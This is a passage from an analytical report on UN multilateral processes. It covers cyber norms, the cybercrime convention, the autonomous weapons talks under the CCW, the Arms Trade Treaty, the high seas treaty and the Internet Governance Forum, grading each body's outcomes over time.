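There is little evidence that the norms have restrained states. The 2021 expert group reported that malicious incidents had grown in scale, severity and sophistication. Meyer, a senior adviser to ICT4Peace, judges that states have often disregarded the norms they agreed to. His main example is the malware that states have placed in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems. Placing it there goes against the purpose of the norms, though a state could claim that unused malware breaks none of them.

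The ban on proxies seems to have been no more effective. At the July 2026 plenary, states said that the line between government operations, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers was increasingly blurred, and that some governments used proxies so that they could deny involvement.

The norms may still have had some effect. Attacks would probably have increased anyway as more services moved online, and some governments may have held back from attacks they would otherwise have carried out. But an attack that never happened leaves no record, and governments keep their operations secret, so claims of restraint rest mostly on assumption, even though there is public evidence of violations.

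### Circular motion or a shared framework

In 2021 Meyer argued that the expert groups had produced "more circular motion than real progress". He thought the sixth group had mostly reprinted the 2015 norms with thin annotations, and that its recommendations often just suggested that somebody might consider doing something. Later events partly support him. The 2025 report added no norms and left the dispute over international law to the Global Mechanism. In a statement that year, Russia reopened a point that had seemed settled in 2013.

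Others see a framework that states built in stages. In 2005 fifteen experts could not agree on a report. By 2015 every UN member had endorsed a list of norms, and by 2025 they also had a directory and a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. Australia described the final report as consolidating decades of work since the first expert group. Meyer was more positive by January 2026. He wrote that the new forum's importance "should not be underestimated", though he wanted states to review each other's compliance, which the forum does not yet require.

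The two views are compatible because they are based on different measures. The groups wrote new rules only until 2015. After that, more states took part and the institutions and procedures around the rules grew, but states made hardly any progress in agreeing on the rules' content. A forecaster who counted only consensus reports would miss this slowdown, because the 2021 and 2025 reports count as successes just as the 2015 one does.

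### The cybercrime treaty

The UN did produce a binding treaty on a related subject, cybercrime. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for a Russian proposal to set up a committee to draft it. The United States and the European Union's members voted against.

Unlike the expert groups, this committee had a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its rules also let it decide by a two-thirds majority if attempts at consensus failed. At the last session, in August 2024, Iran demanded votes on removing several human rights safeguards and lost by wide margins. Under a strict consensus rule, Iran could have blocked the text.

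The Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote on 24 December 2024, almost five years after creating the committee. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

The convention is a weak precedent for a treaty on state conduct, although Russia presents it as proof that existing law is not enough and that such a treaty should follow. The convention requires states to outlaw offences such as breaking into computer systems, and to share electronic evidence with each other. It targets criminals, whom nearly every government wants to catch, and does not restrict governments' own cyber operations. The major powers would give up far more by accepting binding limits on their intelligence services and armed forces.

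Critics also question whether the treaty is an improvement. Global Partners Digital considers it a grave threat to human rights and fears that a treaty on state conduct would have similar problems. The outcome scale does not reflect these objections.

### Score

Each expert group is counted separately, from the year the UN formed it. The other bodies are counted from the year of the resolution that created them.

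| Body | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert group (2004) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second expert group (2009) | Influential report | Influential report | |
| Third expert group (2012) | Non-binding text | Non-binding text | |
| Fourth expert group (2014) | Non-binding text | Non-binding text | |
| Fifth expert group (2016) | Nothing | Nothing | |
| Sixth expert group (2019) | Non-binding text | | |
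| First open-ended working group (2018) | Non-binding text | | |
| Second open-ended working group (2020) | Non-binding text | | |
| Cybercrime committee (2019) | Binding rules (not in force when adopted) | | |

The 2010 report gets its grade because the Assembly told the next group to take it into account, and the 2015 experts named it as a basis for their norms. The 2013 group ranks higher because the 2015 report, which the Assembly asked all states to follow, repeats the 2013 group's main points on law.

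The grades for the sixth expert group and the two working groups are generous because, although all three produced agreed texts on how states should behave, much of the content repeats the 2015 norms. The Global Mechanism is too new to grade.

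## The autonomous weapons talks: thirteen years without a treaty mandate

In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided to discuss autonomous weapons. They have since agreed on eleven non-binding principles, but never on negotiating a treaty. Most of them wanted to start negotiations in November 2026, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate".

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, according to UN guidance cited by the legal news site Jurist. The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its five protocols set specific rules on subjects such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and supporters of a treaty want to add a sixth on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block it.

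### From informal meetings to eleven principles

In November 2013 the convention's member states agreed only to hold an informal meeting. Delegates met for about a week each year from 2014 to 2016, mostly to hear from specialists and discuss what counts as an autonomous weapon. In December 2016 the convention's Fifth Review Conference created the expert group, which first met in November 2017.

The group's main product so far is a list of guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in November 2019. In summary:

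- the law of war applies fully to these weapons;
- humans remain responsible for decisions to use them;
- the way people and machines work together should keep their use lawful;
- states must ensure accountability, including through a human chain of command;
- states must check whether a new weapon would be legal before they adopt it;
- developers should guard against hacking, theft and terrorist use;
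- designers should assess risks and reduce them;
- states should consider whether the technology could help them to obey the law of war;
- policymakers should not treat the machines as if they were human;
- policies should not hold back peaceful uses of the technology;
- the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the subject.

Most of these principles restate duties states already had. They ban nothing and leave open how much control a person must keep over an attack, which is the question that matters most to supporters of a treaty.

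### The 2023 mandate

At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating, but they got only ten more days of talks in 2022. Human Rights Watch (2024) accuses a handful of major military powers of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block such proposals.

Pressure from outside the convention grew in 2023. In October the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross called for new international law. Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations.

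That November, the CCW's parties agreed to a weaker mandate, asking the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could all accept the wording. The group had up to 20 days of meetings in 2024 and 2025 and two more weeks in 2026, when its mandate ended.

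The Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text" and revised it as the sessions went on. The idea was to ban weapons that cannot comply with existing law and regulate the others. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The convention's annual meeting that November did not take this further. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, reported that the meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

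Support then grew quickly. WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, reports that more than 70 states were ready to negotiate by the end of the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined the call. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among them, just over half of the convention's 128 parties.

The expert group had to weaken its final report to adopt it by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United States and Russia forced the removal of key safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets that AI selects, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The second cyber working group had reached consensus in much the same way.

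### How many states want binding rules

Halfway through the Review Conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states as supporters of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). This is probably an upper estimate of firm support, because Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument.

Action on autonomous weapons draws more support in the General Assembly, which has taken up a resolution on them every year since 2023, first in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in plenary. The committee vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, in 2024 and 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour in the committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support in the Assembly has been high but roughly flat,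 while the number of states ready to negotiate within the CCW has risen sharply.

At least 65 of the states that voted yes in 2026 were not among the campaign's 98. A government can support these resolutions without committing to a treaty. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to all UN members. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiations", in the words of Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

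### The proposals at the Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. On 22 October, 50 states that supported a treaty, including Brazil, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Mexico, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. The Irish-led group wanted the experts to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). That would have given the experts almost as many days in one year as they had in the previous three.

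At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a one-year deadline, which about a dozen states supported. A clear majority backed a slower version, with a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

The main legal dispute was whether existing law is enough. Russia argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms and largely wanted each state to set its own controls in line with the laws of war. Most other governments replied that those laws were not written for automated targeting decisions. Israel also opposed a timetable for binding rules, and Britain did not join the 50-state call.

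### The dispute over "negotiate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers. Delegates did much of the later bargaining behind closed doors. Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war and favours a treaty, traces how the proposed mandate changed:

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same proposal, with its main parts in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed |
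| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; later, an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

By two in the morning the draft no longer committed anyone to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. Some delegates suspected this was a tactic. If the delegation really had no such instructions, the majority's concessions on legal status could not have won Russia over, because they addressed a different objection.

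Accounts differ on how much the United States is to blame. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the failure to Russia, while Løvold holds both countries responsible. A Swiss news report quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* names the United States among the opponents. Russia's objections decided the final wording, but it is far from clear that the United States would have accepted a treaty mandate if Russia had given way.

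### What the states agreed

The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. It asked the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The group is to meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The parties will choose between the two, also by consensus, only after the drafting is finished.

Guterres's deadline of 2026 will therefore pass without a treaty. In a video message, he had urged the conference to move towards negotiating one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Russia had removed the second half of that phrase from the mandate.

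### A step forward or a failure

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the result "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". Its foreign ministry noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

The wording of the new mandate gives this view some support. It calls for an instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate called only for elements of one. Russia and the United States both accepted that change, and the group already has a text to build on.

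The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. In June it had called the conference a key opportunity to launch negotiations on a protocol. Stop Killer Robots objected that states were delaying a treaty while armies were already using the technology. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

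Both sides accept that the consensus rule made a treaty mandate impossible in November, but they disagree about whether two more years of drafting can change the opponents' minds. The evidence from 2026 is discouraging. The number of states ready to negotiate more than doubled within months, but the two main opponents did not change their positions, and the September drafting weakened the text. Under consensus, a larger majority helps only if it persuades or embarrasses the states that object.

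### What each reading predicts for 2028

If the Swiss reading is right, the expert group should have a nearly complete draft that sets real limits on autonomous weapons by late 2028. The parties would then have to settle only its legal status. An early sign that this reading is right would be Russia and the United States accepting some prohibitions in the 2027 text.

If the critics are right, the group will spend 2027 arguing over the same passages and end in 2028 with either a text that mostly restates existing law or another extension. Løvold expects states that want a treaty to pursue it in a forum where one objector cannot block it.

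Each side can cite a precedent from the convention's own history. In 2002 its parties agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, without saying whether it would be binding. They adopted it as a binding protocol a year later. That protocol mainly concerns clearing up after a conflict, so armed forces had to give up little. In 2007 the parties agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions, which many armies wanted to keep, and in 2011 they gave up without a protocol.

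Autonomous weapons look much more like the second case. The major powers are developing them and expect a military advantage, and this time the mandate doesn't even include the word "negotiate". A binding protocol by the end of 2028 is therefore very unlikely. A non-binding text is more plausible, because the group has agreed on texts before when they required little of anyone. Another extension is about as likely, since every earlier mandate led to one.

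### Score

The count starts with the decision of December 2016 that created the expert group.

| Age | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (2021) | Non-binding text | The eleven guiding principles of 2019 |
| 10 years (2026) | Non-binding text | The same principles |
| 20 years (2036) | | |

Counting from the 2013 decision instead would lower the five-year grade to "continuation only", because the parties did not endorse the principles until 2019. The ten-year grade would not change.

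## The arms trade and the high seas: two processes that ended in treaties

The Arms Trade Treaty took a little over six years from the creation of the first UN body to adoption, and the high seas treaty took almost nineteen. Both processes began as discussions with no power to negotiate, and both moved to negotiations when the General Assembly decided it wanted a binding text. In March 2013 three states used a consensus rule to block the Arms Trade Treaty, but the Assembly adopted it by vote five days later.

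### The arms trade: from study to negotiation

Conventional weapons are all weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones. States had tried to regulate the trade in them since the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, drafted a convention that they never adopted. In 1997 a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners proposed a code of conduct for arms sales, and campaigners took up the idea. Woolcott, the Australian diplomat who later presided over the final negotiations, writes in *Arms Trade Treaty* that by 2006 many states had noticed that international law regulated the trade in bananas more tightly than the arms trade.

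In December 2006 seven governments, including Britain, Japan and Kenya, put a resolution to the UN General Assembly. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and set up an expert group to study whether an arms trade treaty was feasible and what it might cover. According to the United Nations, the resolution passed by 153 votes to 1, with 24 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against.

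About 100 states sent in their views. According to NTI, the expert group had members from 28 countries, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and met three times in 2008. The Small Arms Survey (2009), a Swiss research project, judged that the experts could not reach even tentative conclusions on what a treaty should cover or whether it was feasible. The experts recommended further discussion.

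The Assembly therefore created an open-ended working group in December 2008, by 133 votes to 1 with 19 abstentions. It told the group to look for parts of the experts' report on which consensus could develop (UN General Assembly, 2009). The group met twice in 2009 and issued a procedural report with no recommendations.

Neither body had recommended negotiations. The process moved forward because the United States changed its position. In October 2009, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced that the country would support treaty talks. Its key demand was that the talks run by consensus, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Supports Arms Trade Treaty Process* reports. Clinton argued that consensus would win the treaty the widest possible support and avoid loopholes. Critics replied that it would let a single country stall the talks or weaken the text.

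The UN General Assembly moved from discussion to negotiation with resolution 64/48, *The arms trade treaty*, of 2 December 2009. The resolution called a four-week conference in 2012 to write a legally binding treaty, and turned the working group's remaining sessions into a preparatory committee. When the First Committee approved the draft resolution in October, only Zimbabwe voted against it, while China, India, Pakistan and Russia abstained.

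### Two conferences without consensus

The conference opened in July 2012 and lost almost two days to a dispute over the status of Palestine and the Holy See. Its president, Roberto García Moritán of Argentina, presented a full draft on 26 July, one day before the end. The next morning the United States said the talks needed more time. Cuba, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela then said the same, according to *A pause for reflection* (Acheson, 2012). The conference closed without a treaty.

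That December the Assembly called a final conference for 18 to 28 March 2013. It kept the consensus rule and made the July draft the starting point. It also told the conference's president to report back as soon as possible afterwards. This seemingly routine instruction, Woolcott's "off-ramp", gave supporters a legitimate way to bring the text to the Assembly, which decides by majority.

The final conference had only nine working days. Diplomats had settled the dispute over Palestine and the Holy See beforehand, so work could start at once. Woolcott issued three drafts, each stronger than the one before.

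On the last day Iran, North Korea and Syria objected, complaining that the text favoured exporters over importers and left out their proposals (Acheson and Fihn, 2013, *The failure of consensus*). Mexico then urged Woolcott to adopt the treaty anyway, arguing that the UN has no definition of consensus. Mexico's own chair had done the same with the Cancún climate text in 2010. Several states supported Mexico's proposal, but Russia called it "a manipulation of consensus" (Fox News, *Iran, North Korea and Syria block UN arms trade treaty*). China and India also opposed bending the rules. Woolcott ruled that there was no consensus and that the conference had not adopted the treaty.

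### Adoption by vote

Kenya, on behalf of a group that included Britain, Mexico and the United States, introduced a resolution to send the text to the Assembly. On 2 April 2013 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Angola and Cape Verde later said they had meant to vote in favour, which makes the result 156 to 3, with 22 abstentions, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status*. The three states that voted against were the same three that had blocked the conference.

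The consensus rule applied only to the conference, so the Assembly broke no rule by voting. The vote also imposed no obligations on the three objectors, which could stay out of the treaty. Woolcott probably made the vote easier to defend by refusing to follow Mexico's suggestion, because nobody could say that he, as president, had ignored the conference's rules.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could in principle take the same route, but without the American sponsorship that the arms trade resolution had in 2013.

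### What the text and the treaty lost

The Assembly adopted the conference's text unchanged, so the treaty kept the concessions that supporters had made in the hope of a consensus they never reached. Acheson and Fihn, who covered the talks for Reaching Critical Will, say these concessions include a narrow range of weapons and types of transfer, and incomplete rules on ammunition and parts. They conclude that negotiators should stop accepting the consensus rule, and point to the 1997 treaty on landmines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which states negotiated without it.

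Their criticism of the text is persuasive, but negotiating without the consensus rule would also have carried a risk. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, had voted against the process until it got that rule. Without the rule, supporters might have had a stronger treaty several years earlier, but the United States might have opposed it from the start.

China, Russia and India gave different reasons for abstaining. China said it favoured regulating the trade but not "pushing through a treaty at the General Assembly", according to Naharnet's *China Says U.N. Arms Treaty Lacks Consensus*. Russia complained that the text did not ban supplies to unauthorised armed groups, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Warns It May Not Sign Landmark UN Arms Treaty* reports. India, then the largest arms importer, feared that exporters could impose conditions on their customers, according to IDSA's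 *India abstains and exposes the Arms Trade Treaty*. Of the three, only China objected to the vote itself, and it joined the treaty in 2020.

The United States did the reverse. It sponsored and signed the treaty, then announced in 2019 that it would not become a party. Russia and India have never signed. How a large exporter voted in 2013 was therefore a poor guide to whether it would join, and it is hard to blame the vote for the most important absence, that of the United States.

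That absence leaves a large gap, because the United States and Russia together made almost half of the world's exports of major arms in 2021–25. The US share was 42%, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute. Russia's was 6.8%, down from 21% in the previous five years, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia ranked third biggest arms exporter in 2021-2025 despite sharp fall* (2026), which uses the same data. France, Germany and China, the other three of the top five exporters, are all parties to the treaty.

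*Universalisation* (2026), from the British conference centre Wilton Park, reports that 86% of the top 50 exporters are parties to the treaty or signatories, which is a more favourable figure. But this measure counts a small exporter as much as a large one, and it includes countries that signed but never ratified.

The Arms Trade Treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014 and had 118 parties in August 2026, according to *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026). Growth has slowed, and only seven states joined in the five years to January 2026.

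### Effects on arms transfers

The Arms Trade Treaty bans a transfer if the exporting state knows that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, the state must assess the risks, such as the risk that the buyer will use the arms to violate human rights. It must refuse the export if it finds an "overriding risk", but each state makes this judgement for itself.

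The treaty's clearest effect is on national rules. *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, a Geneva study, found that parties had generally implemented the treaty's bans through their laws and policies. It also found that exporters used very similar criteria to assess the risk of serious violations of human rights and the law of war. The study did not examine which exports they approved.

Evidence on actual exports is limited and not encouraging. Bromund and Mosley (2023), in *How Progressives Enable China's Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty*, argue that China joined to win praise and did not change its behaviour. They wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, so their account of motives should be read with some caution. SIPRI notes that Germany, also a party, supplied 31% of Israel's imports of major arms in 2021–25, when some states were increasingly concerned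 about civilian deaths in Gaza and Israeli violations of the law of war. This shows how much a party can still sell in a contested case, though it doesn't by itself show that Germany broke the treaty.

Openness is a better test of the treaty than the total volume of trade, which the treaty was never meant to shrink. Parties must report their exports and imports every year. *The 2026 Report* (2026) by ATT Monitor, a civil society project that tracks the treaty, found that the reporting rate for 2024 and the share of parties whose reports were meaningfully transparent were both the lowest so far.

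### The high seas: ten years of discussion

The high seas are the waters beyond any state's jurisdiction, which usually ends 200 nautical miles from the coast. They make up almost two-thirds of the ocean. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to protect the marine environment there but contains no global procedure for creating protected areas.

On 17 November 2004 the General Assembly created an open-ended working group to study the conservation and sustainable use of marine life in these waters. Its mandate did not mention a treaty. The group first met in February 2006 and held nine meetings over the next nine years.

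Among its members, developing countries wanted a share of the benefits from marine genetic resources, such as genes from deep-sea microbes that might lead to new drugs. Many argued that these resources were the common heritage of mankind, the same idea that kept the major powers out of the Moon Agreement. The European Union cared most about protected areas and environmental assessments. Some states, including the United States, Russia and Japan, doubted that a new treaty was necessary.

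The breakthrough came in June 2011, when the group recommended dealing with four subjects "together and as a whole":

- marine genetic resources, including how to share the benefits;
- protected areas and similar measures;
- environmental impact assessments;
- training and technology for developing countries.

The package made the developing countries and the European Union allies, because neither could get its own priority without the other's. At the Rio+20 summit in 2012, states still could not agree to start negotiating a treaty, but they promised to decide by September 2015 whether to develop one. In January 2015, the working group recommended a legally binding treaty.

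The Assembly accepted the recommendation without a vote on 19 June 2015, in resolution 69/292. This decision turned discussion into negotiation, although formal bargaining began later. A preparatory committee met four times in 2016 and 2017 to recommend elements of a text. It made separate lists of the points on which most delegations agreed and the main points in dispute. In December 2017 the Assembly called a negotiating conference.

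### A treaty by consensus, with a vote in reserve

Like the later cybercrime committee, the conference could decide by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. The Assembly planned four sessions, with the last in the first half of 2020, but the pandemic delayed the fourth until March 2022. A fifth session that August ended before delegates could agree. The conference's president, Rena Lee of Singapore, announced a deal on 4 March 2023, after delegates negotiated through the night.

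The conference adopted the treaty on 19 June 2023 without a vote, and Russia dissociated itself from the consensus. It is impossible to know whether Russia would have blocked the text under a strict consensus rule. It had little reason to try under the actual rule, because the majority could have outvoted it.

The treaty also places fewer demands on the major powers than its subject suggests. It doesn't apply to warships, and it leaves fishing and seabed mining largely to the organisations that already regulate them. On genetic resources, richer parties will pay into a fund. The treaty's principles on these resources include both common heritage and the freedom of marine research, which let each side claim support for its view.

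The treaty reached its required 60 ratifications in September 2025 and entered into force on 17 January 2026. By then, China had ratified it, the United States had signed but not ratified it, and Russia had done neither.

### Effects on protected areas

The treaty has not yet created any protected areas. Parties must first propose an area and consult on it, and a scientific body must review the proposal before the conference of the parties decides. The first conference, which will set up this process, is due by January 2027. Parties must already assess the environmental effects of planned activities on the high seas, but this requirement has applied for less than a year, which is too short to judge whether it changes what they do.

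Regional bodies created most of the existing protected areas on the high seas. The best known is in the Ross Sea off Antarctica, which the region's marine conservation commission agreed to protect in 2016. That commission decides by consensus, and China and Russia have repeatedly blocked further protected areas around Antarctica. Under the new treaty, a three-quarters majority can create a protected area if efforts at consensus fail. A party that objects can opt out on limited grounds.

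This is an advantage, but the parties still can't overrule existing organisations. Where a regional body already controls fishing, the conference can only recommend that the body limit it. The conference could therefore declare a protected area easily and still leave fishing, the main pressure on marine life, to a body that one state can block.

### How long each stage took

The years in the table run from the resolution that created the first body.

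| Stage | Arms trade | High seas |
|---|---|---|
| First body created | December 2006 | November 2004 |
| Recommendation | August 2008, for more discussion: 1.7 years | January 2015, for a binding treaty: 10.2 years |
| Decision to negotiate | December 2009: 3.0 years | June 2015: 10.6 years |
| Adoption | April 2013: 6.3 years | June 2023: 18.6 years |
| Entry into force | December 2014: 8.0 years | January 2026: 21.2 years |

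Most of the difference in duration arose before negotiations began. The arms trade experts had to examine a possible treaty from the start, while the high seas group spent years on whether one was needed. Once they had a mandate, the high seas talks took eight years, compared with just over three for the arms trade. They covered four subjects and lost about two years to the pandemic. The consensus rule doesn't explain the gap, since the arms trade process was faster despite having the stricter rule.

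### Score

Each process has a single score that covers it from its first body onwards, because the later bodies worked towards the same treaty. The arms trade expert group also has its own score.

| Process or body | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms trade process (2006) | Influential report | Binding rules (in force) | Binding rules (in force) |
| Arms trade expert group alone (2006) | Influential report | Influential report | Influential report |
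| High seas process (2004) | Continuation only | Influential report | Binding rules (not yet in force in 2024) |

The arms trade expert group's grade is generous because its report settled very little, although the Assembly did base the arms trade working group's mandate on it. The high seas process gets its ten-year grade because the Rio+20 declaration built on the efforts of the high seas working group. That working group would get the same three grades if graded alone, since the four subjects of its 2011 package became the main parts of the treaty.

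## Forums created only to talk: the internet, migration and forests

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has met every year since 2006 and has never had the power to make rules. In December 2025 the General Assembly made it permanent. UN talks on migration and forests also began without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and each led to a non-binding text.

The arms trade and high seas processes also began as discussions, but the General Assembly later gave them a mandate to negotiate treaties. It never did this for the forums on the internet, migration and forests. Of these three, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is the most useful for forecasting what the UN's new dialogue on AI will achieve, because the two have similar designs.

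### The compromise at Tunis

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) came out of the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The main dispute at Tunis was over who should control the internet's address system. ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinated domain names under US government supervision. Many governments wanted an intergovernmental body to take over, but the United States, the companies and engineers who ran the network, and many civil society groups opposed this.

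The summit's final agreement, the Tunis Agenda, left ICANN in place and vaguely promised governments "enhanced cooperation". Its paragraph 72, which appears in IP Justice's *The Mandate of the IGF*, asked the Secretary-General to convene a "new forum for multi-stakeholder policy dialogue", meaning one where companies, engineers, academics and campaigners take part alongside governments.

Paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda lists twelve tasks for the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), such as discussing public policy, sharing good practice and advising on how to make internet access cheaper in developing countries. Under paragraph 77, the forum is neutral and non-binding and must not duplicate other bodies' work, according to BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's paragraph 72 and the forum that could not decide*. The IGF therefore has no authority over ICANN or anyone else.

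One of the IGF's twelve tasks allows it to make recommendations "where appropriate". In practice, its meetings end with "messages", which are meant to record points of agreement without committing anybody.

The Internet Governance Forum's 2023 meeting in Kyoto had 9,279 participants from 178 countries, many of them online. An advisory group of about 40 people chooses each meeting's sessions from public proposals. Between meetings, volunteers work on single subjects in groups called dynamic coalitions. More than 170 national, regional and youth forums have copied the format.

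### Renewal, then permanence

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) began as a five-year trial. The UN General Assembly renewed it for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015. According to a 2019 column published by APC, a network of civil society groups, the first renewal met with hostility and the second with much less.

States reopened the old dispute about governments' role during the third review, in 2025. Some, particularly in the G77 and China group of developing countries, wanted a separate forum for governments only. Late objections challenged several dozen paragraphs of the draft, and a compromise version met the same kind of objections a few days before the deadline. According to Afnic, which runs France's internet domain, the Assembly's president then stepped in, and the Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 17 December.

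The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) makes the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) "a permanent forum of the United Nations" with a secretariat in the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs. It also calls on the IGF to work on a dialogue among governments, with all other participants present, but gives it no new power to make decisions.

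Both camps could accept a permanent UN forum. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, explains that governments seeking more control saw it as a step in that direction. Supporters of the multi-stakeholder model hoped that it would attract more ministers, and that technology companies would follow them.

The IGF became permanent without secure funding. It had long relied on voluntary contributions, and the resolution only invited the Secretary-General to propose more sustainable funding. CircleID's *The First Casualty* criticises budget-driven cuts to accessibility for people with disabilities ahead of the next meeting. That meeting will be held in Nairobi and online from 14 to 18 December 2026 (APC, 2026).

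The decision is weak evidence of impact, because governments have few reasons to close a forum that costs them little and does not bind them.

### Two studies of the IGF's impact

*Net Effects* (Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to measure what the IGF has achieved. The researchers worked for the DNS Research Federation, a British non-profit, and concentrated on 2016 to 2023. They held 44 interviews with 48 people, 29 of them in person at the Kyoto meeting, and used software to analyse 1,548 documents, mostly IGF workshop proposals and transcripts, containing more than 12 million words.

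The team distinguished between direct effects, where it found strong evidence that the IGF had influenced an outcome, and indirect ones, where the IGF was one influence among several. It listed four direct effects:

- more internet exchange points, particularly in Africa;
- rules that allow community networks, which local people own and run where commercial providers see no profit;
- the spread of national and regional forums, of which there were 162 in 2023;
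- a new generation of leaders from developing countries.

The last two are mostly growth in the IGF's own network. They may be valuable, but they are little evidence of whether the talks changed policy.

The evidence on community networks is better. Between 2016 and 2023, these networks came up in 118 sessions at the IGF, and Argentina, Bolivia, Kenya and Mexico introduced licences for them. The timing alone is weak evidence that the IGF had an influence, but when Brazil's telecoms regulator, Anatel, recognised community networks in 2020, its announcement cited a manual by one of the IGF's dynamic coalitions. This is the clearest written link in either study between the IGF's work and a government's action.

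The evidence for indirect effects is thinner. A private-sector interviewee credited the IGF with shaping the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies to remove terrorist content, "particularly in Berlin". The Berlin meeting was in November 2019, six months after the pledge's launch, so those talks can only have affected what came later. Another interviewee said that Brazilian legislators who attended in Berlin used what they learned in a bill on disinformation, which stalled in the lower house in 2023.

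The biggest claim, made by Caeiro and colleagues, is that years of discussion at the IGF softened positions on US supervision of the domain name system before the formal proposals that led to its end in 2016. This is plausible, since the subject had divided governments at Tunis and the IGF was one of the few places where all sides met. They also treat the subject's disappearance from the IGF's annual reports after 2016 as a sign that everyone accepted the result, but people may have stopped discussing it simply because the decision had been made.

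The second study is *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum* (2025), by ICANN and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access and open standards. Each of its short cases describes a problem, then related IGF sessions, then later progress. The two organisations admit that the IGF's impact is "difficult to trace" because others carry out the solutions elsewhere.

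This layout makes it easy to assume that earlier events caused later ones. One case covers DNSSEC, a security standard that protects against forged answers when a computer looks up a web address. By April 2025, 93% of top-level domains used it. But ICANN's contracts require the newer generic domains to adopt the standard, so the IGF isn't needed to explain much of that figure. Among country domains, which ICANN can't compel, the share was 66%.

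### Testing the claim about African exchange points

Both studies credit the IGF with helping to multiply Africa's internet exchange points, the sites where networks pass traffic directly to each other. Without one, an email between two people in the same city may travel through another continent. ICANN and the Internet Society report that Kenya's exchange cut typical delays from 200–600 milliseconds to 2–10 and saved local providers almost $1.5 million a year.

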